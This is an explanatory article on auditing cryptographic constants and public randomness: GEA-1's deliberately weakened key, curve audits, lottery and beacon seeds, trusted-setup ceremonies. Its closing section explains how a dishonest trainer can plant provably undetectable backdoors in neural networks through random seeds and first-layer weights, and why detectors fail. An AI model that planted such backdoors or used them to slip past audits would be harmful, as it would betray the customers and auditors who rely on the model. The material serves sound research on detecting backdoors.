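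ISO had already adopted Streebog in October 2018, but in 2019 the missing explanation led it to postpone its decision on Kuznyechik, even without an attack.

### The missing key bits in GEA-1

An attacker can directly exploit the hidden structure in GEA-1, a cipher that phones used to encrypt data sent over GPRS, an early mobile internet service. GEA-1 has a 64-bit key, so an attacker should need about 2^64 attempts to find it. *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (Beierle, Derbez and colleagues, 2021) shows how to recover the cipher's starting state in about 2^40 attempts, or 17 million times fewer.

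GEA-1 fills three shift registers, A, B and C, from a 64-bit seed that depends on the key. A shift register is a row of bits that moves along one place at each step and feeds some bits back into the row. The cipher XORs the three registers' outputs and encrypts the message with the result.

Each starting bit in a register is the XOR of certain seed bits, and the weakness arises because some starting bits are determined by others. Suppose a three-bit seed r, s, t fills a register with r⊕s, s⊕t and r⊕t, where ⊕ means XOR. The last bit is always the XOR of the other two, so the register can start in only four of its eight possible states. This filling rule has rank 2 because only two of the three bits are independent. In GEA-1, registers A and C together hold 64 bits, but the rule that fills them has rank 40, so the pair can start in only 2^40 states.

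An attacker can therefore deal with register B separately. Leurent, in *Cryptanalysis of GEA-1 and GEA-2*, a talk by one of the co-authors, describes the steps:

1. Compute the output of register B for each of its 2^32 possible states and store the results.
2. Run A and C from one of their 2^40 joint states and combine their output with 64 bits of known cipher output. This leaves what B must have produced.
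3. Look that up in the stored results, and repeat with the next joint state until there is a match.

The attack needs 44.5 GiB of memory. The attacker learns the cipher output by guessing part of the message, such as a standard header.

To test whether this could be an accident, the researchers simulated a million filling rules of the same type and found no rank lower than 55. By the 3-in-N rule, the chance of a rank of 40 or less is below about three in a million. The true chance is probably far smaller, since no trial came close to 40, but the simulation alone isn't enough to estimate how much smaller.

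The simulation also shows why auditors have to imitate the real procedure. If every combination of seed bits were equally likely, the chance of rank 64 − k would be roughly 3 × 2^(−k²). The lowest rank in a million trials would then usually be no lower than 60. Rank 55 would have a chance of about 2^−79, yet it turned up in the million simulated rules. An auditor who used the simpler formula would have confidently accused an innocent designer.

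A designer also had a reason to aim for 40 bits, since Leurent points out that French rules in the 1990s allowed the export of cryptography with 40-bit security. After the 2021 paper appeared, a spokesperson for ETSI, the European standards body responsible for GEA-1, told the magazine *Vice* that it had followed export rules limiting the cipher's strength. This confirms that the limit was deliberate, although users who saw a 64-bit key had no way of knowing about it.

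### Comparing standard curves with simulated ones

Sedlacek, Suchanek and colleagues (2022) built *DiSSECT*, a general tool for comparing standard elliptic curves with simulated ones. They collected the largest public database of standard curves and generated more than 250,000 others by imitating the procedures of four standards. They then computed 22 properties of the curves and used automated methods to look for standard curves that differed from the simulated ones. They report deviations that point to possible weaknesses but do not show that any curve is weak.

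Whether a curve looks unusual depends on which procedure for generating curves the auditor simulates. The Bitcoin curve, secp256k1, has a small discriminant, which is unusual among curves with random coefficients but not among simulated curves that also have a = 0. The overlap between Brainpool's coefficients also looks ordinary when the auditor simulates Brainpool's own procedure.

The base point of secp256k1 is double a point whose x-coordinate is only 166 bits long. A random 256-bit number would be this short about once in 2^90 tries. The designers must have derived the base point from a shorter number, but the standard doesn't say how. Like any other choice of base point, this one gives nobody an advantage in key agreement.

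### Oddities found after the fact

Anyone who examines a number for long enough will find something unusual about it. Suppose an auditor measures 22 properties on each of nine curves, for a total of 198 tests. If each test has a one-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999^198, or about 18 per cent. An auditor who reports only the strange result and omits the 197 ordinary ones makes an honestly chosen curve look manipulated.

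Perrin's slides include an extreme case, a test that scores every table by the number of entries it shares with π. A random table scores about 1 and π scores 256. This gap isn't evidence of hidden structure in π, because any table would get the highest possible score on a test built around it.

The best protection is to fix the list of tests before looking at the constant. For a constant that people have studied for years, an auditor can instead test for properties that others have already named, such as the designers' stated criteria. Resistance to differential attacks was one of the five criteria in the ISO memo, so Perrin did not invent that test to suit π.

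The auditor should also correct for the number of tests by dividing the acceptable chance of a false alarm by that number. To keep the total chance at 1 per cent over 200 tests, the auditor should count only results rarer than one in 20,000. This works even if the tests overlap, but it needs many simulations. If DiSSECT's 250,000 curves are divided equally among the four standards, each has about 62,500, and only about three of those would pass the threshold for any one test by chance.

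The correction also has to include tests that the auditor tried and forgot, which are hard to count honestly. This makes no difference for π, because odds of one in 2^1601 would still be tiny after correcting for any number of tests people could have run. But a few dozen forgotten tests could determine whether a one-in-10,000 oddity is significant.

An explanation of an oddity is more convincing if it also predicts something the auditor hasn't used yet. The zero bits in NIST's seeds, for example, led to a generator that reproduced whole seeds. Similarly, the formula for π uses about 83 bits of choices to reproduce a table that would normally take 1,684 bits to specify. The match with the 40-bit export limit is weaker confirmation for GEA-1, because investigators might have found a match with 48 or 56 bits just as persuasive. Most of the evidence about GEA-1 comes from the simulated ranks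 and the later admission.

### Passing and failing the test

A constant can pass every test because nobody has looked for the right structure. The table π was public from 2012, but the first partial description of its structure appeared in 2016 and the simple formula only at the end of 2018. (For neural networks, researchers have even proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some backdoors are impossible to find by testing.)

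A system can also be weak for other reasons even if its constants are free of a particular flaw. Beierle and his co-authors found no loss of rank in GEA-2, the successor to GEA-1, but they could still break it in about 2^45 steps with 12,800 bits of known cipher output. *Refined Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Ciphers GEA-1 and GEA-2* (Amzaleg and Dinur, 2022) describes the need for this much output as the main practical obstacle to the attack.

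Failing a test does not prove that somebody meant harm. The AES table looks far less random than π, and its designers chose it openly because it resists attack. Only about one in 2^54 random tables would resist linear attacks as well as the table in the NSA's Skipjack cipher does. Somebody evidently selected or built that table, and the choice made the cipher stronger against linear attacks.

An auditor who finds unexplained structure therefore still has to ask the designer for the reason. Perrin thinks users don't need to know whether π is a backdoor. He advises against using or standardising either Russian algorithm until the designers explain the whole design process. This advice is easy to follow where there is a well-explained alternative such as AES, but harder in Russia, where a 2019 law made the national algorithms mandatory.

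## Generating public values that nobody could choose

The designers of the Russian table π could not settle the argument about it, because nobody had watched them search and they said they had lost the program. Somebody who needs a new random-looking value can avoid such a dispute by taking the randomness from a public event that hasn't happened yet. The same steps work for a constant, a sample of ballots to audit or the seed of a training run:

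1. Write down the complete rule that turns the random input into the final value, including the code and what to do if the input arrives late or not at all.
2. Name the future event that will supply the input, such as a particular lottery draw.
3. Publish the rule and the event in several places that record the date, along with a commitment, a hash that fixes a file so that nobody can change it later unnoticed.
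4. Wait for the event.
5. Run the code on the result and publish everything, so that anyone can repeat the calculation.

The designer still has freedom in writing the rule, but can't aim at a particular result without knowing the input.

A designer could still quietly publish 1,000 commitments to different rules and then reveal only the one that turned out well, which gives about 10 bits of freedom. They could also find an excuse to abandon a run with a disappointing result and announce a new run. The announcement should therefore contain the rule itself as well as its hash, appear where people will notice it, and state that the first result stands.

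### The Million Dollar Curve

*Trap Me If You Can* (Baignères, Delerablée and colleagues, 2015) proposed generating an elliptic curve this way from national lottery draws. The project's website, CryptoExperts' *Million Dollar Curve*, documents each step. On 27 January 2016 the team committed to the security criteria and the program that searches for a curve. Two days later they committed to a list of 260 future draws and the program that turns the results into a seed. The draws ran from 1 to 14 February. The next day the team published the results and ran the search, which found an acceptable curve on its 29,535th iteration.

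Five of the draws did not take place as planned, four of them probably because of the Brazilian Carnival. The team had already committed to ignoring missing draws, so it did not have to choose how to handle them.

The rule for turning draws into a number assigns each possible result of a lottery its own place in a list, counting from 0. Suppose one lottery draws two numbers from five, with 10 possible results, and another draws three from six, with 20. If the first result has place 7 and the second has place 11, the combined number is 7 + 10 × 11 = 117. Every pair of results gives a different number from 0 to 199, and all are equally likely if the draws are fair. The team also had to fix the order of the lotteries in advance, since swapping these two would give 11 + 20 × 7 = 151.

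They posted their hashes in about ten places, including a web certificate, a tweet, a video and a sound recording. One copy is no longer visible because the photo-sharing site that hosted it later suspended their account, but their paper's entry in a public archive of cryptography research records both hashes.

The team had also published a practice version, the Three Cents Curve, and warned people not to use it. They invented its dates and finished its design in December 2015, two months after the draws that supplied its seed. They could therefore have fitted the design to the results. Anyone who repeats the calculation will still find it correct, so an auditor also has to check the dates of the commitments.

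### Commit and reveal

A group of people can also create a random value themselves. Each picks a number from 0 to 99, and they add the numbers and keep the last two digits. The result is random if at least one person picks at random and nobody else knows that number when choosing. But if they announce their numbers in turn, the last person can pick a number that produces any result they like.

In a commit-and-reveal protocol, everyone first publishes a hash of their number and reveals the number only after all the hashes are in. They must add a long random string to the number before hashing it, because otherwise anyone could hash all 100 possible numbers and see which one matches. Nobody can change their number after seeing the others, but the last person can still refuse to reveal theirs. *SoK*, a survey by Choi, Manoj and Bonneau of ways to generate public randomness, calls this the last-revealer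 attack.

Suppose five people use this method to pick one of 100 batches of ballots for an audit, and agree to leave out anyone who fails to reveal. Dan and Eve are colluding. They have tampered with ballots and want the audit to pick one of the 20 clean batches, numbered 0 to 19. The three honest participants reveal 41, 17 and 88, which add up to 146. Dan has committed to 29 and Eve to 64, so they can choose among four results:

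| Who reveals | Total | Batch audited |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 146 | 46 |
| Dan | 175 | 75 |
| Eve | 210 | 10 |
| Both | 239 | 39 |

Eve reveals her number, Dan says his laptop has crashed, and the audit goes to batch 10. The others can't distinguish this from a real crash.

A group of k colluders can choose from up to 2^k results, so each colluder adds at most one bit of freedom. With four results to choose from, Dan and Eve have a 59 per cent chance of getting a clean batch, compared with 20 per cent in a fair draw. If they wanted a constant with a one-in-a-million weakness, their chance would rise only to four in a million. Reaching 65 per cent would take 20 colluders in total. Commit-and-reveal can therefore be good enough for generating a curve even where it is useless for choosing an audit sample.

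Restarting whenever somebody fails to reveal their number makes things worse, because a single cheat can keep refusing until the result suits them. Organisers can instead require a deposit that participants lose if they don't reveal. Or participants can give each other shares of their numbers in advance, so that a large enough group can reconstruct any number that is withheld. This works only if the participants who collude are too few to reconstruct the honest numbers early.

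Ethereum, a large blockchain (a shared ledger that many computers maintain), has the same problem. It uses a running random value called RANDAO to choose which participants will propose its next blocks of transactions. Each proposer contributes a signature that their key fully determines, so they can't choose it, but they can leave it out by withholding their block. *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum* (2024) explains that somebody who controls the last two proposers before a new selection can compute four possible values in advance and pick one, though they forfeit any block they withhold.

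### Comparing public sources

Most designers would rather use an existing source of randomness than organise a group. The common ones differ in who could cheat and what evidence they leave:

| Source | Who could cheat | What it would cost them | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice thrown in public | Whoever supplies or throws the dice | Loaded dice and the risk of a witness noticing | Witnesses and video |
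| Lottery draws | Whoever controls the last draws | Corrupting a lottery's staff or machines | Lottery archives and newspapers |
| NIST beacon | NIST, or an intruder in its systems | Very little for NIST | Signed chain of past values |
| drand beacon | Enough operators acting together | Recruiting or hacking several organisations | Signed values anyone can check |
| Bitcoin block hash | Miners | Rewards for the blocks they discard | The blockchain, which many computers copy |

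Dice are popular for election audits because voters can understand them. Colorado's rules call for a seed of at least 20 digits (about 66 bits), which people make by rolling ten-sided dice at a public meeting. A published program then uses the seed to pick the ballots. To protect against a loaded die, several people can each bring one, roll them all for every digit, and keep the last digit of the total. That digit is fair if at least one die is fair and the rolls don't influence each other. Officials also have to publish the list of ballots before the dice are rolled, or they could arrange the list to suit the seed.

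Rigging an early lottery draw achieves nothing, because later draws change the seed unpredictably. Someone who controls the last draw and already knows all the others can choose among its possible results. A draw of six numbers from 49 has 13,983,816 of them, which gives the attacker nearly 24 bits of freedom. CryptoExperts call this the "last draw attack" and rely on independent lotteries in different countries, so that an attacker would have to rig all the last draws. Time also limits the attacker, because each result considered requires a new search through thousands of candidate curves.

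In a mailing-list discussion of the *Million Dollar Curve*, Bernstein (2016) pointed to an insider who had installed hidden software on the computer that drew numbers for Hot Lotto, a US lottery on CryptoExperts' list, and who won a $14.3 million jackpot. This shows that lotteries are easier to corrupt than they look, although someone who rigs one for money removes at most a few bits of randomness from a seed made from hundreds of draws. In reply, Maxwell (2016) preferred to first fix every use of the random value in a hashed document. Ideally, he wrote, designers would provide a program that takes the seed and generates the implementations and even the papers.

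Other everyday sources have drawbacks too. *The importance of rigidity in cryptographic standards* (Baignères, 2016) notes that people can partly predict the weather a few days ahead and that the operator of random.org can trivially manipulate it. The paper concedes that lotteries, its own choice, have a bad reputation.

### Randomness beacons

A randomness beacon is a public service that issues signed, timestamped random values at set times. NIST's beacon publishes 512 bits every minute. According to NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, each value combines the output of at least two generators, and the cryptographer Ron Rivest encouraged the project because a beacon could help audit voting machines.

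Each value includes a hash of the previous one, so NIST can't rewrite an old value without breaking the chain, but it could still choose new ones. Choi and colleagues describe how a dishonest operator could encrypt the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a secret key and publish the results. These would look random to everyone else, but the operator could predict every one. Because of Dual EC, some people may not want to rely on NIST alone.

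A user can combine values from two beacons, but the operator who publishes second could adapt its value to the first. To prevent this, NIST's design has each beacon commit to a random value before releasing it. Each operator has to commit before seeing the other's value, though either can still withhold its own.

NIST published a draft of its beacon's reference document in 2019 and planned a final version for 2022, but the project page still lists a draft. In an April 2026 copy of its page, NIST calls the service a beta version and a prototype. It also warns people not to use the values as secret keys, because they are public. NIST and the University of Colorado Boulder run another beacon, CURBy. According to Quantum Computing Report, CURBy takes its raw randomness from measurements on pairs of entangled photons. Physicists can test these measurements for signs that the results were fixed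 in advance.

The drand beacon spreads trust over several organisations. Protocol Labs, Cloudflare, EPFL, Kudelski Security and the University of Chile founded the League of Entropy, the group that runs the beacon, in 2019, according to Protocol Labs' *Announcing the League of Entropy Mainnet Upgrade*. The operators hold shares of a private key, and a minimum number of them (the threshold) must cooperate to use it. In each round they jointly sign the round number, and a hash of the signature becomes the random value. Each round has only one valid signature, so the operators can't choose the value.

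If enough operators colluded, however, they could compute future values in secret. This would be as useful as choosing the values, because they could commit to a derivation rule already knowing that it would give the result they wanted. An auditor should therefore ask whether the designer, or anyone close to the designer, operates part of the beacon. Whether the operators deserve trust is a judgement about them as a group, and a16z crypto's *Public randomness and randomness beacons* treats the question of when it is acceptable to rely on an honest majority as open.

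drand is still running. League of Entropy's *Q1 Resharing ceremony and maintenance* belongs to a 2026 maintenance plan in which operators renew their key shares every quarter. Programs on Ethereum can now check drand's values efficiently, according to drand's *Verifying the quicknet beacons on Ethereum* (2025), thanks to an upgrade to Ethereum earlier that year. A project that names a distant drand round should still say what happens if the service closes. The Ethereum contract *future drand*, for example, stops working if drand halts or moves, and its developers would have to deploy a new one.

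### Hashes of Bitcoin blocks

Bitcoin adds a block to its ledger about every ten minutes. Computers called miners compete to find a block whose hash is small enough, and the winner earns a reward. A designer can name a future block and use its hash as the random input.

A miner can bias the result by discarding a valid block with an unwelcome hash. Pierrot and Wesolowski calculated how much this helps in *Malleability of the blockchain’s entropy*. If the attacker has a share α of all mining power and a random block suits them with probability μ, this strategy succeeds with probability μ/(1 − α(1 − μ)). For a coin toss decided by one block, an attacker with a quarter of the mining power raises their chance of winning from 50 to 57 per cent. The expected cost is one seventh of a block reward, which was about 1.8 bitcoins, or $7,600, when a bitcoin cost $4,260. The reward has since halved twice.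 Preparing the attack a day ahead raises the chance to 74 per cent.

By the same formula, an attacker has little chance of obtaining a value with a rare property. If only one value in a million suits the attacker, controlling a quarter of the mining power raises the odds to just 1.33 in a million, because an honest miner will usually find a block before the attacker finds a suitable one. A block hash is therefore much safer for choosing a curve than for deciding a close contest, at least against this simple strategy.

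### Making the calculation slow

An attacker who wants to choose between inputs has to know before the deadline what result each would give. If the calculation takes longer than the time left, the attacker can't tell which input to prefer.

*Verifiable Delay Functions* (Boneh, Bonneau and colleagues, 2019) uses stock prices as an example. Suppose a lottery takes one bit from each share, depending on whether its price rose or fell that day. A trader who can change the direction of k of the prices in the last few seconds can calculate 2^k outcomes and pick the best. If calculating an outcome takes an hour, the market will close before the trader knows any of them.

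Each step of the calculation must depend on the one before, so that extra processors don't help. Hashing a value over and over works, but anyone checking the result must repeat the whole calculation. *A random zoo* (Lenstra and Wesolowski, 2015) proposed a function called sloth that is faster to check than to compute. It takes square roots modulo a large prime. Modulo 23, for instance, a square root of 13 is 13^6 = 6, which can be checked by squaring 6, since 36 = 23 + 13. With a 2,048-bit prime, finding one root takes about 2,000 multiplications in sequence, while checking it takes one. Sloth chains many such roots to make the delay as long as desired.

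Lenstra and Wesolowski used sloth in a protocol called unicorn. In a version Baignères describes, the organisers collect tweets with a certain hashtag until a deadline and add a webcam picture of a car park. They publish a hash of this material immediately, then start the slow calculation. Anyone who tweets something unpredictable knows that nobody could have started the right calculation before seeing that tweet. Participants don't need to commit and reveal, and one honest contribution is enough. But tweets can disappear, which makes the record harder to check years later.

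The organisers have to allow for attackers with faster computers. Suppose they collect contributions for 10 minutes and the calculation takes an hour on their own hardware. A machine five times faster would take 12 minutes, which is too long to help an attacker, but one ten times faster would take only six. An attacker with several of these faster machines could wait for the other contributions to arrive, try many of their own in parallel and submit the best before the deadline. A calculation that takes the organisers ten hours would give a comfortable margin.

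A delay also fails if the attacker can guess the inputs early. *Randomness beacons from financial data in the presence of an active attacker* (Landis and Bonneau, 2025) considers a trader who calculates the results for many plausible closing prices in advance, then trades to push the market towards the price that gives the most favourable result.

Checking sloth still takes longer as the delay grows. The result of a verifiable delay function (VDF) can be checked quickly even when the delay is very long. A well-known kind repeatedly squares a number modulo N, where N is the product of two secret primes. Starting from 2 with N = 33, ten squarings give 2^1024, which is 16 modulo 33. Somebody who knows that 33 = 3 × 11 can skip most of this work. Powers of 2 modulo 33 repeat every (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 steps, and 1024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 20, so it is enough to calculate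 2^4 = 16. N is therefore a constant with a trapdoor, and whoever made it could avoid the delay. An auditor has to ask where N came from, or look for a VDF that doesn't need a secret to set up.

The assumption that nobody knows a shortcut also needs testing. The Ethereum Foundation designed a VDF called MinRoot, which repeatedly takes fifth roots, and cryptographers described attacks on it in 2023. Ethereum still relies on RANDAO without a delay function.

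### Ceremonies for values with a trapdoor

Some systems need public values that have a trapdoor. The cryptocurrency Zcash, for example, uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that a payment is valid without revealing the amount. The public parameters for these proofs include points τG, τ²G, τ³G and so on, where G is a public curve point and τ is a secret number. Somebody who knew τ could forge proofs and counterfeit coins. A beacon can't supply τ, because then everyone would know it.

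The designers instead hold a ceremony, in which many people create the parameters together and nobody learns τ:

1. The first participant picks a secret number a and publishes aG, a²G, a³G and so on.
2. The second participant picks a secret b and multiplies these points by b, b², b³ and so on. The hidden number is now ab.
3. Later participants do the same, each with a new secret.
4. Each participant proves that they know their own secret and used it on the previous points, then destroys it.
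5. After the last participant, the organisers do one more round with a number from a public beacon.

The toy arithmetic used for Dual EC, with powers of 5 modulo 23, shows the first two published values after each of three participants:

| Participant | Secret | First value, 5^τ | Second value, 5^(τ²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 5^3 = 10 | 5^9 = 11 |
| Second | 5 | 10^5 = 19 | 11^25 = 20 |
| Third | 7 | 19^7 = 15 | 20^49 = 10 |

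The final τ is 3 × 5 × 7 = 105, though none of the participants needs to know that. If the first and third collude, they know that τ is 21 times the second participant's secret. To find that secret, they must work out which power of 10 gives 19, a discrete logarithm problem that is impractical to solve at real sizes. If the second participant chose at random, τ is also random, whatever the others did. One honest participant who destroys their secret is therefore enough to keep τ random and unknown.

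The proofs in step 4 prevent the last participant from publishing parameters built from their own secret alone. The beacon in step 5 stops them from trying many secrets until the final parameters have some property they want. An earlier protocol prevented this by having participants commit to their secrets at the start. But Bowe, Gabizon and Miers (2017) point out that organisers then had to name everyone in advance, and participants had to protect their secrets until the end. Their protocol uses a beacon instead, so people can join, contribute and leave.

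The difference shows in the size of Zcash's ceremonies. The first, in 2016, had six participants. For its Sapling upgrade in 2018, Zcash used the new protocol in two phases. The first phase, Powers of Tau, produced parameters that other projects could also use. The second adapted them to Zcash and received more than 90 contributions, according to Electric Coin Company's *Completion of the Sapling MPC*. Both phases ended with a beacon value.

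More participants help only if their failures are independent. If each participant independently had a 90 per cent chance of being dishonest or hacked, all six people in a six-person ceremony would fail 53 per cent of the time, but all 90 people in a 90-person ceremony would fail only about once in 13,000 ceremonies. A flaw in software that everyone used could expose all the secrets. Valsorda reduced this risk for Zcash by writing a separate version of the program in Go, and the Zcash Foundation (2018) encouraged participants to devise their own precautions.

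Ethereum's 2023 ceremony, which created parameters for a cheaper way of storing data temporarily on the network, was far larger. The Ethereum Foundation (2024) counted 141,416 contributions over 208 days. Contributors had to sign in with an Ethereum address or a GitHub account, which made the ceremony harder to flood but couldn't guarantee that each contribution came from a different person. The organisers also accepted special contributions that needed more time or unusual equipment, including one from a satellite (Ethereum Foundation, 2023).

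An auditor can download the transcript of such a ceremony and check that every contribution builds on the one before, and participants can check that the transcript includes their own. Nobody can check that other participants destroyed their secrets, so people who took part honestly have the strongest reason to trust the result.

### A fresh value for each key

Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by generating a new value for each key instead of sharing a constant. ML-KEM, the key-agreement method that NIST standardised in 2024 to resist quantum computers, needs a large matrix of random-looking numbers. For each new key, the program draws a new 32-byte seed, expands it into the matrix with a hash function and includes the seed in the public key. Sending only the seed also saves space, because the matrix in the middle-sized version has 2,304 numbers below 3,329 and would take up 3,456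 bytes.

Users don't all share one matrix, so nobody can plant a weakness in it that affects everyone. Attackers also can't do one huge calculation and reuse it against millions of people, as they could with a shared Diffie–Hellman prime. Users still share some constants, including the modulus 3,329 and the size of the matrix, but these are small numbers that leave little room to hide a weakness.

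This is practical because nearly any random matrix will do, whereas most random elliptic curves are unusable. Lenstra and Wesolowski proposed a compromise called trx, a service that regularly produces new curves using unicorn. Baignères says it can generate several a day, so users could change curves often without searching for their own.

An auditor can check an ML-KEM product by creating several keys and comparing the seeds inside them. If two seeds are the same, the product is reusing a matrix, and the auditor has to ask who chose it. Different seeds suggest fresh randomness but don't prove it, because a manufacturer could compute them all from a secret key.

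## What a dishonest trainer can do with seeds and initial weights

Someone who trains a neural network for a customer normally generates all the random numbers for it alone. The customer receives the finished weights and usually has no record of where the starting values came from.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The bank can measure the program's accuracy on applications it has kept back. But a dishonest company could have prepared the program so that a tiny change to any application, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested, turns a refusal into an approval, and could then sell these changes to applicants. The paper proves that, for some simple networks, the company could do this while running the agreed training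 program on the agreed data, by tampering only with the training program's random numbers, which cryptographers call its coins.

### A secret key in the random features

The proof applies to learning over random features, a method that uses a network with one hidden layer. The program draws the hidden layer's weights at random and then trains only the output layer. The output layer classifies an input by the sign of a weighted sum of the hidden units' values, which are called features.

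In one version, each feature is cos(2π(g·x + b)), where x is the list of input numbers, g is a list of random weights from a normal distribution (the bell curve), and b is a random number between 0 and 1. The term g·x is the sum of the products of matching entries in g and x.

The dishonest trainer has a secret list of numbers, the key, and uses hidden weights for which g·key is always very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding the key to an input then moves every cosine by an odd number of half turns, which reverses its sign. The total changes sign too, whatever output weights the training produced. Here is a small example with the key (1, 1), the input (0.3, 0.2) and b = 0:

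| Hidden weights g | g·key | Feature before | Feature after adding the key | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 1.8) | 2.5 | −0.90 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| (−0.4, 0.9) | 0.5 | 0.93 | −0.93 | 0.4 |
| (1.2, −2.7) | −1.5 | 0.43 | −0.43 | 0.3 |

The total goes from −0.31 to 0.31, so a refusal becomes an approval.

The key in this example is larger than the input, but the key in the theorem is small. It changes about d^ε of the input's d numbers, where ε can be any positive constant. If the input has a million numbers and ε is 1/4, the key changes about 32 of them. But the proof is about what happens as d grows, so it doesn't guarantee that a key of this size would be well hidden.

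The trainer also has to be careful about who sees the key in use. Anyone who obtains both the original and the changed version of an application can subtract one from the other to recover the key, then use it on other applications.

### What "undetectable" means

Suppose a detector is any program that examines a finished network and answers yes or no to the question of whether it has a backdoor. Its advantage is the difference between two probabilities:

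advantage = |Pr(yes for a backdoored network) − Pr(yes for an honest network)|.

A detector that guesses at random has an advantage of 0, and a perfect one has an advantage of 1. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient detector has a negligible advantage. A detector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size n. Its advantage is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other fraction of the form 1/nᵏ, where k is fixed.

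Goldwasser and her co-authors proved that a backdoor can stay hidden from detectors with access to every weight and all the training data. It stays hidden even if the trainer also reveals the random values used in training, because the doctored values look like honestly generated ones. An auditor who only asks the trainer to publish the initial weights therefore can't tell whether the trainer chose them honestly.

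The proof assumes that it is impractical to find approximately shortest vectors in an arbitrary lattice, which is a regular grid of points. Anyone with an efficient detector could use it to find such vectors. Experts believe the task is impractical even for quantum computers, and cryptographers have studied problems of this type closely because new encryption standards rely on them.

The researchers' second construction is for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Its security depends on the difficulty of the planted clique problem. In this problem, a coin toss decides whether each pair of people in a large group are friends. Somebody then secretly picks a smaller set of these people and makes them all friends with one another. Researchers assume that nobody can efficiently detect this set if it is small enough.

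Both theorems cover only networks with a single hidden layer. Developers usually train all the layers, and nobody has proved that these backdoors would survive such training. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave the question open.

The backdoor in the cosine construction is still undetectable, but it turned out not to give the trainer a power that others lack. Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out that someone without the key can efficiently find changes that work better than those made with it.

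### Hiding a backdoor from unlimited computing power

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, dealt with that weakness and extended the result to networks with many layers. Their theorem has three conditions:

- The first layer has fewer outputs than inputs. The program draws its weights from a normal distribution and never changes them.
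- The later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. If two inputs to these layers are a distance D apart, their outputs are between αD and βD apart, for fixed positive numbers α and β.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The second condition excludes most ordinary classifiers, which reduce an image to a few category scores. It fits networks that turn each image into a long list of numbers that other software uses to compare images.

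Here the trainer can make a large change to an input while leaving the output almost the same, whereas in the 2022 constructions a small change to the input changes the answer. A system that compares images by their outputs could then treat a visibly altered image as a match for the original.

The trainer's secret is a pattern of +1s and −1s that barely changes the first layer's output when added to an input. Suppose the layer has four inputs and one output, with weights 0.8, −0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Adding the pattern (+1, −1, −1, −1) to any input changes the output by 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.6 − 0.7 = 0. Anyone could find this pattern by trying all 16. For an image of 784 pixels there are 2^784 patterns, too many to try, and a useful one has to leave every output of the layer nearly unchanged.

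Honest networks have such patterns too. A layer with n inputs and m outputs has 2^n patterns, and each has a chance of roughly κ^m of shrinking all m outputs to a fraction κ of their typical size. Some pattern should therefore do so when 2^n × κ^m is about 1, which gives κ = 2^(−n/m). With 10,000 inputs and 100 outputs, κ is 2^−100.

This resembles Dual EC, where a number d linking the two points always exists and security depends on nobody knowing it. A trainer who picks the pattern first and then draws weights to fit it knows the secret. Someone who sees only the weights has to search for a pattern, and under standard lattice assumptions no efficient method finds one nearly as good as the trainer's.

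### Why examining the weights is not enough

Starting from a pattern slightly changes which weights the trainer is likely to draw, because weights with more good patterns come up more often. Suppose there were only three possible sets of weights, with 9, 10 and 11 good patterns. An honest trainer would draw each with probability 1/3, but the dishonest one would draw them with probabilities 9/30, 10/30 and 11/30. The best possible test flags only the third set as dishonest, with an advantage of 11/30 − 1/3, or about 3 per cent. More computing power wouldn't improve the test, because it already uses complete information about all three sets.

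Bogdanov and his co-authors proved that, for large random layers, the number of good patterns varies little from one set of weights to another, so no test can have an advantage much above √(m/n), apart from a logarithmic factor. Training the later layers reveals nothing more, because the dishonest trainer trains them exactly as an honest one would. This part of the theorem needs no cryptographic assumption. The lattice assumption is needed only to show that outsiders can't find a pattern of their own.

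The advantage is small but not zero, and the researchers give a simple test that comes close to the limit. It adds up the squares of all the first-layer weights. If each weight has variance 1, honest weights give a total of about mn. The doctored total is lower by about m, because each output's weights have almost no component in the direction of the pattern. The total naturally varies by about √(2mn), so the shift is only √(m/2n) standard deviations. Assuming the totals follow a bell curve, somebody who uses this test to judge a network that is equally likely to be honest or doctored would do little better than guessing:

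| Inputs n | First-layer outputs m | Shift in standard deviations | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 256 | 0.40 | 58% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.07 | 51.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.007 | 50.1% |

An auditor with many networks from the same trainer could do better by averaging across them. For the middle row, about 1,800 doctored networks would shift the average by three standard deviations. The trainer could avoid this by planting the backdoor in only a few of them.

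### How strong the new backdoor is

The researchers measure a backdoor's strength by dividing the smallest output difference that an outsider can efficiently produce by the largest difference the trainer's pattern leaves. A strength above 1 means the trainer has an advantage. For n inputs and m outputs, the guaranteed strength grows roughly as 2^(n/m)/√(nm), but falls as the later layers distort distances more. With 10,000 inputs and 100 outputs, the formula gives about 10^27 before that reduction. A common type of unit multiplies negative values by 0.01, so each layer can reduce the guarantee by a factor of 100. Five such layers would reduce it to about 10^17.

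The researchers also built a small network for Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 pixel images of clothing. A simple classifier that used the network's output reached about 89 per cent accuracy, compared with at most 84 per cent for purely linear models. Altering an image of an ankle boot with the secret pattern changed the network's output less than replacing it with an image of another ankle boot did.

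This shows the mechanism working, but the theorem guarantees very little at that size. With 784 inputs and 256 outputs, the strength formula gives about 0.02, and the table above shows that even a simple test has some chance of detecting the change. The paper leaves the exact chance of detection at practical sizes to future work.

They separately tested outsiders' chances of finding such a pattern in single layers with 100 inputs. With 10 outputs, the planted pattern left a difference of 1.6 × 10^−10, while the best of three search methods got down to 0.03. An honest layer of this size would almost certainly have no pattern with a difference much smaller than one part in a thousand, so someone with unlimited computing power could expose the planted one by trying all 2^100 patterns. The researchers suspect that no practical test can detect the backdoor, but they haven't proved it. A standard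 statistical test for normality did not flag a planted layer with 30 outputs.

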